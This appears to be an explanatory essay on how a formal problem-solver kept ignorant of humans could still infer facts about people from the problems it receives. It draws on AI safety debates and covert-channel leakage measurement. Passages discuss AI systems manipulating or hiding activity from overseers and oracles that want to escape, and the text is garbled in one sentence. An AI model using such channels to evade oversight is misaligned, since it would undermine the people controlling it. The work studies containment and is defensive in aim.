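# How much an AI learns about people from the problems they pose and the answers they keep

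## Why the questions people ask matter to an AI kept ignorant of people

Some AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, have proposed building a powerful problem-solver, here called the solver, that knows nothing about human beings. Its developers would train it only on mathematics, physics or engineering, with no human writing, pictures or conversation in the data. Its users would send it only formal problems, such as a theorem to prove, an equation to solve or a structure to optimise within stated limits. The researchers hope the solver would never acquire a human model, meaning any internal representation that lets a system predict what people want, believe, approve of or do. One version of the proposal, STEM AI, adds tools for inspecting the system's internals, so that developers can check that it is not reasoning about anything outside its technical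 domain.

Even when an AI is kept ignorant of people, people choose the problems it solves, and they choose them for reasons. The query stream is the whole series of problems that reaches the solver, including their order, timing and repetitions, and it carries information about whoever sent it. The question is how much a solver could infer about the people from the problems, and whether anyone can set an upper limit on that amount.

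### The case for leaving people out

The main statement of the case is *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), which imagines an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its operators first run it on invented city data and inspect the results. The plans look sensible and come with supporting arguments and metrics. For Kumar and Garrabrant, how far the operators should trust these plans depends largely on whether the AI has a human model. Without one, it can hardly produce a good-looking plan unless it knows about transit, so a plan's appearance is evidence of its quality. An AI with a human model can instead learn what people approve of, and its output will tend to fool them wherever a good-looking bad plan is easier to compose than a good one. The operators want an independent audit, and an AI that has learned what they approve of undermines it, much as a student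 who prepares from past papers instead of the material spoils an exam as a test.

Keeping human models out of an AI reduces the selection for flaws that people miss, but doesn't eliminate it. Operators who reject flawed plans and rebuild the system after each rejection favour versions whose flaws they don't notice, whether or not the system models humans. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the one a human model creates, because it acts much less often.

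Their other main argument concerns implementation mistakes. If a team has a sound theory of safe AI but implements it badly, the system's behaviour will depend on its knowledge in some way that nobody intended, and Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that this knowledge had little to do with people. Their example is a flipped sign, which makes a system minimise what it should maximise. This seems less dangerous if the objective is an abstract puzzle score than if it is a detailed encoding of human preferences. They treat manipulation as a risk of the same kind. Hiding activity from overseers or persuading them is far easier with a psychological model that predicts which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook, and a design that models people accurately needs little alteration to use that model against them.

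Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher then at DeepMind, has pointed out a weakness in the audit argument. A system that passes such an audit has produced something people want, so it must have got information about their wants from somewhere. Kumar and Garrabrant partly concede this, writing that even tasks that seem independent of people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". A transit problem is plainly about people, but they extend the point to puzzles, which carry information about their designers, and more of it if someone has tuned the puzzle to encode a human-centred problem.

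In Yudkowsky's unfinished dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Alice keeps restricting a question-answering AI to make it safe. She proposes not telling it about humans, but Bob answers that it might deduce a lot from its own code. They end with a machine that outputs proofs of theorems fixed in advance, within standard set theory, to a verifier that prints a 0 or a 1 and then burns. Bob agrees that this might work but calls it useless, because most of the work in his field is thinking up the theorems, and letting the machine suggest them would give it back a rich channel for influencing people.

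Alice's example of a worthwhile question was the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems now produce computer-checked proofs of results of that rank, so using an AI only for formal problems is practical. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran four machine checks on the proof that Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude, with no errors. But the leading systems are built from human text. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how the language models that now prove theorems were first trained on billions of lines of code and mathematical writing.

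*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes a much smaller system that comes closer to the specification. The agent starts from three axioms and one inference rule of propositional logic. It searches for proofs, adopts every theorem it reaches as a future target, and keeps as lemmas the general theorems that it has trouble proving again. It discovered tens of thousands of theorems this way. Ota and colleagues used human-written problems only to evaluate it. A solver trained this way would have encountered nothing selected by people except the axioms before it received users' queries, which is a reason to examine those queries closely.

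### What a stream of formal problems gives away

Suppose an institute uses a solver on a project it wants to keep secret. On Monday at nine it asks for the lowest-energy shape of a chain of 300 links. The links come in twenty kinds, and a table gives the attraction between each pair of kinds. The institute doesn't mention biology. The solver returns two shapes of equal energy. Forty minutes later the institute sends a second problem, which uses the same chain with one link changed and starts from the first of the two shapes. It sends nothing more until Tuesday at nine.

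Anyone who knows that proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds, can recognize the subject from the choice of problem. The order and timing of the problems show that somebody reads the answers, acts on them within the hour, changes one thing at a time and stops for the night. Both shapes were correct by the stated test and the institute went on with one of them, so its staff may care about something that the problem left out. Any sign of which answers people accepted, rejected, edited or asked for again is feedback, if it reaches the solver or its training.

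The secret is the fact about people meant to stay unknown, in this case which project the institute is pursuing. The observer is whoever tries to infer it. A channel is any feature of the interaction that the observer can see and whose value depends on the secret.

How much an AI learns about people through these channels depends on how they use it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays Konstantin Kakaes's contrast in Quanta Magazine between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. A single prompt shows what someone wanted proved, while months of guidance also show which approaches the expert abandoned or returned to and how long each decision took.

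The required form of an answer can itself be informative. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) study oracles, AI systems that can affect the world only by answering questions, and assume that they have unlimited intelligence and want to escape. Their low-bandwidth oracle must pick its answer from a list that its operators believe to be harmless. If the list names the companies on a stock exchange, the reward might range from one for picking the week's best performer to zero for picking the worst. The operators could send the oracle a description of this reward, but Armstrong and O'Rourke note that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could deduce their aim without being told. They consider this convenient because it allows for goals that people can recognise but cannot define. In a solver meant to stay ignorant of people, it is a leak, and the bandwidth limit does not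 prevent it because the list is part of the input and the limit applies only to the output.

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, does keep human approval out of its training, though it still receives the question. It earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody sees its answer and an automatic system scores that answer against events. The rest of the time, the operators switch it off without a reward before anyone reads the answer.

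### Counting in bits

Armstrong and O'Rourke measure answers in bits. Picking out one of 1,024 possible answers takes 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024. Bits also measure what an observer learns.

One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss, or in the answer to any yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. More generally, if an observer gives a hypothesis probability p before an observation and q after it, the observation supplies log₂(q/p) bits in its favour. Seeing the coin land raises the probability of the side that came up from 1/2 to 1, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the observer considers 1,024 projects equally likely to be the institute's, learning which one it is raises that project's probability from 1/1,024 to 1, a gain of 10 bits. If the twenty kinds of link leave only 64 candidates, the true project's probability rises to 1/64, so the observer has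 gained log₂(1,024/64) = 4 bits and needs 6 more to identify the project.

Entropy is the observer's uncertainty before the secret comes out, averaged over the values it might take. For a secret S whose values s have probabilities p(s),

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. A secret with 1,024 equally likely values has 10 bits.

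Mutual information is the amount of entropy that an observation O removes on average:

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O),

where H(S | O) is the average entropy that remains once the observer has seen O. It is zero exactly when the observation is independent of the secret. Imagine a witness who reports the toss of a fair coin and gets it wrong one time in ten. After the report the observer gives the reported side a probability of 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the report carries 0.53. Or suppose that the 1,024 projects fall into sixteen families of 64, and that the institute's first problem always identifies the family. Entropy then drops from 10 bits to 6 whichever family it is, and the mutual information is 4. Leakage means how much an observation improves the observer's knowledge of the secret, in bits, and mutual information is the usual way to measure it. Kumar and Garrabrant use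 the same quantity for their audit argument: a human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement that is supposed to check them.

One weakness of the measure that matters for a solver is that it is an average, so it can hide a rare but large leak. For example, the narrower secret of whether the institute is pursuing project number 617, with a prior probability of 1/1,024 for yes, has an entropy of about 0.011 bits. No channel can leak more than that on average, yet an observer who learns that the answer is yes gains 10 bits. For this reason, some analysts prefer min-entropy leakage, which tracks the observer's chance of guessing the secret in a single try.

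The formula's other weakness is that it needs a list of possible secrets and their probabilities. One can write such a list for "which project" but not for "what people are like", at least not in the way the definition requires, because nobody can repeat the solver's training in many worlds with different kinds of people and compare the results. A leakage figure therefore applies only to the specific secret it was calculated for. Garrabrant has said that a workable test of whether a system models humans would rest on an intuition similar to the one behind mutual information, but that he never meant mutual information itself to be the test.

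### The solver and the outsider

So far, "the observer" could mean either the solver or an outsider who sees the query stream, such as an employee of the company that hosts the system or a competitor who has obtained the logs. Most of the evidence on what query streams reveal concerns outsiders, so applying it to the solver takes some care.

Twenty kinds of link suggest proteins to an outsider who knows about the world, but not to a solver that has never met biology. For a secret like the institute's project, it therefore seems reasonable to treat the outsider's success as an upper bound on the solver's, so long as the solver sees no more than the outsider and reasons no better. That bound doesn't hold for general facts about people, because the outsider already knows them. An outsider knows that people sleep, and so learns nothing from the nightly gap in the stream of problems except perhaps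 a hint of the time zone. For the solver, the gap may be the first sign that whatever sends the problems stops for part of every day.

The harms also differ. An outsider who identifies the project breaches its secrecy, whereas a solver that identifies it acquires part of a model of humans, which its designers were trying to prevent. This would matter even if the project were public knowledge.

### Whether ignorance can be a safeguard

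Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, came to the question because a system that should answer questions honestly may instead learn to predict what a person would say. A system with no information about people would have no human model to reuse for this. Christiano doubts that anyone can keep a system so ignorant, because the things people make show how their makers think, and because training a system to answer people's questions may already give it enough information to reconstruct how people picture the world. He allows that moderate leakage might be fine, but he would be uncomfortable relying on that. His discomfort reflects a more general distrust of security through obscurity. Such a design is safe only while a fixed set of facts stays hidden from a learner that keeps getting more capable.

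This objection seems to me*

rit* different weight for different secrets. Which project an institute is pursuing goes stale within a few years, and the institute can change projects. That people sleep, divide their labour and prefer short proofs does not go stale, and no institute can replace such facts as it would replace a stolen password. Unless something limits the solver's memory, each of them has to escape only once.

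Shah's objection starts from oversight. When he and Garrabrant debated the question in February 2021, Shah first thought that how much a system models people depends on its task, whoever supplies the feedback. A physics system would model people very little and a marketing system a great deal. Garrabrant answered that the leading safety methods ask people to judge a system's reasoning as well as its results, and that these judgements reveal a lot about the judges whatever the task. Shah agreed that feedback on reasoning teaches a system about people, while feedback on results can contain almost no human information, as when a program checks a proof. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information a physics system receives by ten, a number he admitted to making up, and might add one per cent for a marketing system.

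Shah sees this as a reason against the blind solver. Keeping it ignorant means giving up human correction of how it thinks, and he expects that correction to add more safety than ignorance would. People can still inspect the solver's internals without teaching it anything, as long as their verdicts never reach it or its training. But they can't steer its reasoning towards methods they understand.

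Garrabrant replies that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk, so research should keep both open. A blind solver has to discover how to reason largely by search, and may end up reasoning in ways nobody can follow. He thinks the problem with a system under close human guidance is harder to detect. With perhaps twenty years of work, he thinks overseers might learn to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but he sees no hope of telling a system that models people for legitimate reasons from one that models them in order to manipulate them. This is now his main reason for wanting people left out altogether, ahead of the 2019 arguments.

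They also differ over how far the idea applies. Shah grants that a blind solver somewhat above human ability may well be the lower-risk choice. But a vastly more capable one, if it had goals, would want resources, would study the outside world to get them, and could then learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agrees that nobody should rely on such a system forever, and has in mind using it for a limited technical job before people turn to something else. Shah still thinks the guided approach is more than a hundred times as likely to work.

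A participant in the discussion objected that people leave traces even when they only solve equations for a system to imitate. Garrabrant granted that such side channels exist in theory and would be a worry in the limit, but thought that a system might achieve something great before they interfered. The blind solver relies on the same possibility. How likely it is depends on how many bits of information about people each problem leaks and how many problems a great result requires.

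## How to list and rate the channels through which information escapes

To count the bits that leak from a query stream, we first need a list of the channels they leak through. Computer security researchers made such lists from the 1970s to the 1990s. The US military wanted machines that could hold files at several levels of classification, but a program with access to secret files might pass their contents to a program without clearance even if the obvious routes, such as shared files and messages, were blocked.

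### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program, which Lampson called a service, may leak the data to the program's owner. It could keep the data in memory until the owner next calls it, write them to a file or send a message. The owner also gets a copy of the bill, so the service could encode data in the amount charged. If the owner has another program running on the same machine, the service can signal to that program by varying how much it computes and reads from disk, which changes how fast the other program runs.

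Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, since it is meant to carry some information to the owner. He gave the load on the machine as an example of a covert channel, which nobody intended to carry information. He thought it possible to list the channels of a given system and block them one at a time, but doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

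Lampson's remedy was that a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next, and the customer must determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The customer therefore calculates the bill from published prices, and the service can only accept or refuse the job. To control the program's effect on system load, the operating system might have to slow the program down or add pointless disk activity. Lampson expected this to take a lot of computing resources. If the customer could accept some leakage, putting an upper bound on the capacity of the covert channels would take fewer.

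An institute that uses a solver resembles Lampson's customer, who lets a service learn the data as long as it doesn't pass it on, except that the institute has to worry about what the service itself learns. The rule against memory still helps, because a solver that keeps nothing from one problem to the next can't combine clues from several.

### Finding, measuring and handling channels

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for evaluating secure computers, usually called the Orange Book. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* distinguishes storage channels from timing channels. In a storage channel, one program directly or indirectly writes to a storage location and another reads it. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of the machine to change the response time that another program detects.

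Developers who wanted one of the higher security ratings had to search for such channels and estimate the highest rate at which each could carry data. They compared that rate with a threshold, then removed the channel, slowed it down or made its use auditable.

Program numbering in Unix-like operating systems shows how this worked. Each program gets the next number in a sequence when it starts. A receiver starts two programs in a row and checks whether their numbers are consecutive. A gap means another program started in between, so a sender can signal a 1 by starting one. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) puts the rate of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. Assigning unused numbers at random makes the rate negligible and adds almost no overhead.

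Other channels are harder to deal with. Dividing memory permanently between security levels removes a channel but leaves some of the memory idle. Dummy programs that alter shared resources at random can cut a channel's rate by up to about 75 per cent, but they also slow the machine. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) calculated how much noise delays updates to a database that accepts them only if every user agrees. A user with secret clearance can signal to one without it by voting no, and the designers can make this signal less reliable by having votes fail at random. With fifteen users and a failure rate of 10 per cent, an ordinary update takes about five attempts on average. At 35 per cent, it takes more than 600.

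Auditing leaves a channel open and records its use, in the hope of deterring people from exploiting it. Auditors often can't tell signalling from ordinary work, since both involve the same operations. If the sender has encrypted the message, the auditors can't find out what leaked either.

### Kemmerer's matrix

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) gave developers a systematic way to search for these channels. The analyst makes a table with a row for every attribute of every resource that more than one program can use, such as a file's contents, its size or whether it is locked. The columns are the operations the system offers, such as reading or locking a file. In each cell the analyst writes R if the operation refers to the attribute, M if it modifies it, both letters if it does both, and nothing if it does neither.

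A row with both letters may be a channel. For example, if one operation locks a file and another reports whether it is locked, a sender could lock the file to signal a 1 and leave it unlocked to signal a 0. Kemmerer set four minimum conditions for a storage channel. The sender and receiver must both have access to the attribute, the sender must be able to change it, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and the two must have a way to start the exchange and keep its events in order. For a timing channel, both parties also need a clock or another time reference, and the sender must be able to affect how long the receiver waits. The table shows almost mechanically whether a possible storage channel meets the first three conditions, but finding a scenario that meets the fourth takes imagination and knowledge of the system.

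The analyst must also add indirect references to the table. For example, logging in might refer to the password file and update a list of active users, which another operation displays. The display operation never refers to the password file directly, but its output may depend on that file. The analyst therefore adds an R for the password file to the display operation's column, and repeats the procedure until no new entries appear. The result is the transitive closure of the table.

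Kemmerer claimed only that the method increases confidence that a search has found all the channels. Its results depend heavily on the documents the analyst works from. The National Computer Security Center compared a matrix built from the reference manuals of Secure Xenix, a Unix-like system, with one built from its source code. The matrix from the manuals lacked about half of the relevant operations for one of the three attributes compared, and a third for another.

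Searches also produce false alarms. An automated analysis of a Honeywell system called SCOMP flagged 68 possible illegal flows of information, of which only 14 caused covert channels.

### A matrix for the query stream

The same kind of table works for a solver if its columns record who sets each feature of the interaction and who can see it. "Library style" here means the habits of whoever writes the formal statement, such as how they name variables and which standard definitions they import.

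| Channel | Who sets it | When the solver sees it | When an outsider sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | Scientists and their managers | Always | With access to the text |
| Notation and library style | Whoever formalises the problem | Always, unless software rewrites it | With access to the text |
| Order | Staff and queueing software | If it remembers earlier problems or gets several at once | With access to the logs |
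| Arrival time | Working hours, deadlines, queueing software | If it has a clock or the file has a date | With access to the logs or the network |
| Repeats and follow-ups | Staff who have read earlier answers | If it remembers, or the text refers back | With access to the logs |
| Compute allotted | Managers and scheduling software | If it knows its limit or can measure it | With access to bills or usage records |
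| Feedback | Staff or an automatic checker | If anyone returns it to the solver | With access to the records |
| Retraining data | Developers | Through the changes that training makes | With access to the data or the retrained model |

Information can still escape from an encrypted stream. DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, traces this point to an early paper by Padlipsky and colleagues, who argued that the length of encrypted messages, their addresses and the delays between them can all carry information. Encryption also does not hide the problem from the solver, which has to read it to solve it.

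Analysts are most likely to miss the indirect channels. A solver without a clock can't see arrival times directly, but it can learn something about the time of day if it can measure how much compute it gets, the scheduling software allots less per problem when the machine is busy, and the machine is busiest on weekday mornings. Similarly, developers who withhold all feedback but later retrain the solver only on problems whose answers staff accepted still give it feedback through the retraining.

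The solver also influences one of the rows, because staff choose their follow-ups after reading its answers. Even a solver with no memory of the institute's first problem might work out which of the two shapes the staff preferred. The new chain differs from the old by only one link, so the solver could look for good shapes of similar chains and notice which one the institute started from.

Kemmerer's method needs one change here. He reasonably ignored channels between programs that are allowed to communicate directly, since they don't need them. For a solver, that rule would remove the problem text, which the institute sends on purpose and which probably reveals more than anything else in the table. It is better to treat the text as Lampson treated the bill, as a legitimate channel that also carries information the institute didn't mean to send, and keep it on the list.

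The text of the problems also makes it impossible to meet the strictest standard in this field, noninterference. In 1982 Goguen and Meseguer defined one user as noninterfering with another if the second would see exactly the same outputs had the first never entered anything. No useful stream of queries can meet that standard when the second user is the solver, because different projects need different problems. The remaining task is to find out how much information each channel can carry.

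### Millen's formula

A channel's capacity is the largest leakage it allows, whatever the observer knew beforehand. Analysts of covert channels usually expressed capacity in bits per second and often called it "bandwidth". Moskowitz and Kang disliked this usage because bandwidth is a separate property of analogue signals.

In 1989 Jonathan Millen adapted a definition of capacity from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, to covert channels without noise. If N(t) is the number of different transmissions that take exactly time t, the capacity is

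C = lim (log₂ N(t))/t as t grows without limit.

A receiver who can tell N(t) transmissions apart learns up to log₂ N(t) bits from one of them, and dividing by t gives a rate.

Suppose an observer sees only the gaps between successive problems, and each gap lasts either one hour or two. The number of ways to fill t hours with such gaps, N(t), is 1, 2, 3 and 5 for t = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Every sequence ends with a one-hour or two-hour gap, so N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2). These are the Fibonacci numbers, and the ratio of each to the one before approaches 1.618. The capacity is therefore log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per hour.

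The National Computer Security Center applied the method to a real channel in Secure Xenix, running on an IBM personal computer. The system keeps an entry for each open file in a fixed-size table called the inode table. The sender either fills the last free place in the table or leaves it free, and the receiver then tries to open a file, reading failure as 1 and success as 0.

The time this takes depends on the bit and on whether the table was already full. From a full table, a 1 takes 18 milliseconds and a 0 takes 18.4. From a table with a free place, a 0 takes 18.2 milliseconds and a 1 takes 30, because the sender first has to open a file of its own. Counting transmissions separately for the two starting states gives

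N_full(t) = N_full(t − 18) + N_free(t − 18.4)

N_free(t) = N_free(t − 18.2) + N_full(t − 30).

If both counts grow in proportion to xᵗ, substituting this into the equations gives

(1 − x⁻¹⁸)(1 − x⁻¹⁸·²) = x⁻⁴⁸·⁴.

The largest solution is about x = 1.0336, so the number of possible transmissions grows by roughly 3.4 per cent each millisecond. The capacity, 1,000 log₂ x, is 47.63 bits per second.

A cruder method, which averages the four times and assumes one bit for each, gives 47.28. The two methods diverge when some signals take much longer than others, with Millen's figure higher because it allows for a sender who favours the quick signals. Both methods leave out noise and delays from other programs, since the aim is to find the most that the channel could carry.

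### What the thresholds were for

*A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a rate above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It classes a rate below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most applications. It also recommends that, wherever possible, the system be able to audit any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds. The inode table channel ran at 47.63 bits per second, which was below the high mark but well above the acceptable rate.

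These thresholds are a poor fit for a query stream. About 33 bits are enough to single out one person, because 2³³ is 8.6 billion, slightly more than the number of people alive. A channel at the acceptable limit of one bit per second could carry that much in 33 seconds, and 31.5 million bits in a year. To stay within 33 bits a year, it would have to be about a million times slower, at one bit every eleven days.

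If the institute sends ten different problems during an eight-hour working day, their order alone can carry up to 22 bits, because there are 3,628,800 possible orders. The choice of which ten of the 480 minutes to send them in adds another 67 bits. Giving each problem one of four levels of compute adds 20, and a record of which answers staff accepted adds 10, for a total of about 119 bits. Spread over 24 hours, that is 0.0014 bits per second, roughly one-seventieth of the rate at which the Orange Book recommended an audit capability. Yet 119 bits is more than three times the amount needed to identify a person. The text of the problems can carry far more, about 16,000 bits in a single problem of 2,000 characters.

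The National Computer Security Center admitted in 1993 that no specific policy justified the limits of 1 and 0.1 bits per second. It recommended setting limits according to what the computer was protecting. For example, if a system processes 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each, even a channel of 10,000 bits per second would take over three minutes to leak one image, and an hour of leaking would release less than 0.2 per cent of the archive. But if a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours, a channel of only 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in under eleven minutes, so the limit there should be about 0.002 bits per second.

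The maximum leak rate for the key is its length divided by the time it must stay secret, and the same calculation works for the institute. Identifying the institute's project takes 10 bits, so if the project must stay secret for three years, the limit is one bit every 110 days. A fact such as "people sleep" never stops being true, so a leak at any rate above zero would eventually reveal it.

### Short secrets

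Moskowitz and Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, showed that the problem with capacity is more basic than a badly chosen threshold. They described a noiseless channel that slows with use. The first bit takes one tick, the second takes two, the third takes four, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is n/(2ⁿ − 1), which tends to zero. Millen's formula therefore gives the channel a capacity of zero, yet it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. Another of their examples, also with zero capacity, transmits 100 bits in the first tick and only noise after that.

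Capacity describes what happens in the long run, so it suits long files. For short messages, Moskowitz and Kang proposed a small message criterion, which states what the owners of a system will tolerate in terms of the message's length in bits, the time it takes to get through, and the fidelity with which it arrives. They meant it to supplement capacity and recommended no particular values.

Their slowing channel shows why the length matters. If a tick is one second, the 10 bits that identify the institute's project get through in 17 minutes, but the 33 bits that identify a person take 272 years. The channel is therefore slow enough to keep the person's identity quite safe, but not to hide the project.

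A fidelity criterion that counted only identification with certainty would miss some breaches. An observer who raises the probability of the true project from 1/1,024 to 1/2 has gained 9 of the 10 bits, and most institutes would call that a breach. For secrets that stay sensitive indefinitely, the time limit no longer applies, which leaves a cap on total leakage, however slowly it occurs.

### Channels that combine

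Analysts of secure computers usually rated channels one at a time. The National Computer Security Center noted that a sender could transmit faster by using several together, and suggested adding their rates to approximate the combined rate. But the Orange Book did not require or recommend that developers consider combined channels. A user could also hide a message from auditors by spreading it over several channels, so that each one seemed to carry only noise.

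Adding up the leaks from each channel can underestimate how much a query stream reveals. Suppose the institute sends two problems, X and Y, and wants to hide which one matters. It tosses a coin to decide whether the important one goes first or second, so the order alone reveals nothing. The usage records show that the first job received one hour of compute and the second received ten, but they also reveal nothing alone because they don't name the problems. Anyone who has both the order and the records can tell that the important problem is the one that received ten hours, so the two channels together leak one bit even though each leaks zero bits by itself.

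Two channels can together leak more than the sum of their separate leakages when the same coin toss hides the secret in both, because comparing them cancels out the toss. If each channel's randomness is independent of the others' once the secret is fixed, the joint leakage can't exceed that sum. Before adding up the rows of the matrix, an analyst therefore has to check whether they share a source of randomness, or else measure them jointly.

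### Senders who do not mean to send

All of this work assumed that somebody wants to signal. Kemmerer wrote that using a storage or timing channel requires collusion between a party with access to the information and a party without it, although the first may be a malicious program running without its user's knowledge. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes an attack that may need two Trojan horses, which are programs with a hidden malicious purpose. One feeds secret data into the channel, and the other reconstructs it for a user without clearance.

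The institute's staff have no accomplice and no code. They send problems when they are ready and ask for more compute when they care more. Order, timing, compute and feedback could together carry 119 bits a day, but the staff's habits might use only a few of those, and many of those few would repeat what the day before had shown. Capacity is still a valid upper limit, but it is too high as an estimate of what people give away by accident, perhaps by a very large factor. A better estimate has to start from how people behave.

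Noise also has a different effect when no one is sending the information deliberately. Lampson pointed out that a determined sender can encode a message so that it gets through however faint the signal is, as long as it isn't zero. On Multicians, a website that collects memories of an early time-sharing system called Multics, a programmer recalls a demonstration in which words typed into one program appeared a little later in the output of another, with an occasional X where a letter had been lost. A suitable code would have corrected these errors.

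People who leak information by accident do not add error correction, so a given amount of noise hides more of what they reveal than of what a deliberate sender transmits. But stable habits leak repeatedly, and the repetition corrects some of the errors. If the timing of one day's problems points to the wrong conclusion one time in ten, and the errors on different days are independent, the majority result from five days is wrong less than one time in a hundred. Noise therefore protects a one-time decision by the institute much better than it protects the fact that its staff go home at night.

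Auditing applies least well here because it works by deterring people from misusing a channel, and nobody in the institute is doing that. A complete log of the stream can still help an analyst estimate how much has leaked, but an outsider who obtained it would have the information from most of the channels in the matrix in a single file.

Fixed rules apply better here because they work whether or not the sender has a motive. If the institute gives every problem the same compute and releases problems on a fixed schedule, neither compute nor release time varies with the secret. Lampson had the customer fix the bill in advance for the same reason.

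## How to measure what a single query reveals

To estimate what staff accidentally reveal, an analyst can make a table with a row for every possible secret and a column for every query the observer might see. Each cell holds the probability of that query given that secret. In information theory, this table defines a channel.

### One query as a table

Suppose an observer has narrowed the institute's project to a vaccine, an enzyme for washing powder, a battery or a plan for a power grid, and thinks all four equally likely. The observer sees only the type of the first problem, which may be to find the lowest-energy shape of a chain, the best arrangement of atoms in a lattice, or the cheapest flow through a network. The probabilities are invented.

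| Project | Chain | Lattice | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Enzyme | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Battery | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Power grid | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A vaccine team, for example, starts with a chain three times in four, and otherwise with a network problem about distributing doses.

To work out what the observer learns, we multiply each row by the prior probability of its project, which is 1/4 for every project. The column totals are the chances of seeing each type of problem: 3/8 for a chain, 1/4 for a lattice and 3/8 for a network. Dividing each column by its total gives the observer's new probabilities for the projects after seeing that type of problem.

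| Project | After a chain | After a lattice | After a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Enzyme | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Battery | 0 | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| Power grid | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The observer began with 2 bits of uncertainty about the project. A chain leaves two equally likely projects, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A lattice leaves 0.81 bits and a network leaves 1.25. The average, weighted by how often each type occurs, is 1.05 bits, so the mutual information between the project and the query is 0.95 bits.

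### Why the average misleads

Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) gives an example in which this average is a poor guide to the danger. A program holds a secret 64-bit number, with all values equally likely. If the number is a multiple of eight, the program outputs it. Otherwise it outputs 1. The program therefore reveals the whole secret one time in eight. The mutual information is 8.17 bits, which is an eighth of 64 plus a little for the other cases, in which the observer learns only that the number is not a multiple of eight. This suggests that nearly 56 of the 64 bits are still safe.

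Smith compared it with a program that always outputs only the last nine bits of the number. Its mutual information is 9 bits, so by this measure it leaks more than the other program. But someone who sees its output has only one chance in 2⁵⁵, or about 36 quadrillion, of guessing the number, while someone who sees the other program's output can name the number at least one time in eight.

A mathematician leaks information in much the same way if they usually strip the labels from a problem but one time in eight send a file still named after the project.

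Smith's remedy was to measure the threat directly. The vulnerability of a secret is the probability that an observer guesses it correctly in one try. The best guess is the likeliest value, so

V(S) = max p(s),

where the maximum is over the possible secrets s. After a query the observer guesses whichever secret is now likeliest. Averaged over the queries q, the chance of success is

V(S | Q) = Σ max p(s) p(q | s),

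where the sum is over queries and the maximum is again over secrets. Min-entropy leakage is the factor by which the chance of success has grown, in bits:

L = log₂ [V(S | Q) / V(S)].

In the institute's case, the observer starts with a 1/4 chance of guessing the project. The best guess is right half the time after a chain, three-quarters of the time after a lattice and two-thirds of the time after a network, which averages 5/8. That is 2.5 times the starting chance, so the leakage is log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits. For Smith's first program, the chance rises from 2⁻⁶⁴ to about 2⁻³, a leakage of about 61 bits. The program that outputs nine bits still leaks 9 bits.

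Even so, a single measure can't describe every threat. A program that always outputs everything except the last three bits of the number also leaks 61 bits, because the observer again has a one-in-eight chance of guessing the number. Smith pointed out that this program is worse if the observer has several tries, since eight guesses are enough. But if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the program that occasionally outputs the whole number may be worse, because the observer can tell when it has done so and guess only then.

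Min-entropy leakage also fails to deal with the narrow secret of whether the institute is pursuing project number 617 out of 1,024. An observer who always guesses "no" is already right 1,023 times in 1,024. Learning the answer raises this to certainty, a leakage of 0.0014 bits, even less than the 0.011 bits of mutual information.

### Guesses that are roughly right

Many observers would profit from knowing roughly what an institution wants. A competitor deciding whether to hire biologists or electrical engineers needs to know the institute's field more than its exact project. The measure called g-leakage allows for this with a gain function, g(w, s), which gives the value of a guess w when the secret is s. An observer picks the guess with the highest expected gain, so before the query the secret's g-vulnerability is

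V_g(S) = max Σ p(s) g(w, s),

with the maximum over guesses and the sum over secrets. After the query it is the same quantity calculated with the new probabilities and averaged over queries. The g-leakage is log₂ of the ratio, as before. If a correct guess earns 1 and any other guess earns nothing, g-leakage is the same as min-entropy leakage.

The competitor gains 1 for guessing the right project, 1/2 for a wrong project in the right field, and nothing for a project in the wrong field. The vaccine and the enzyme belong to biology, the battery and the grid to energy. Before the query, any guess has an expected gain of 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. After a chain, guessing the vaccine has an expected gain of 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The best guess is the battery after a lattice and the grid after a network, each also with an expected gain of 3/4. The query doubles the competitor's expected gain, so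 the g-leakage is 1 bit.

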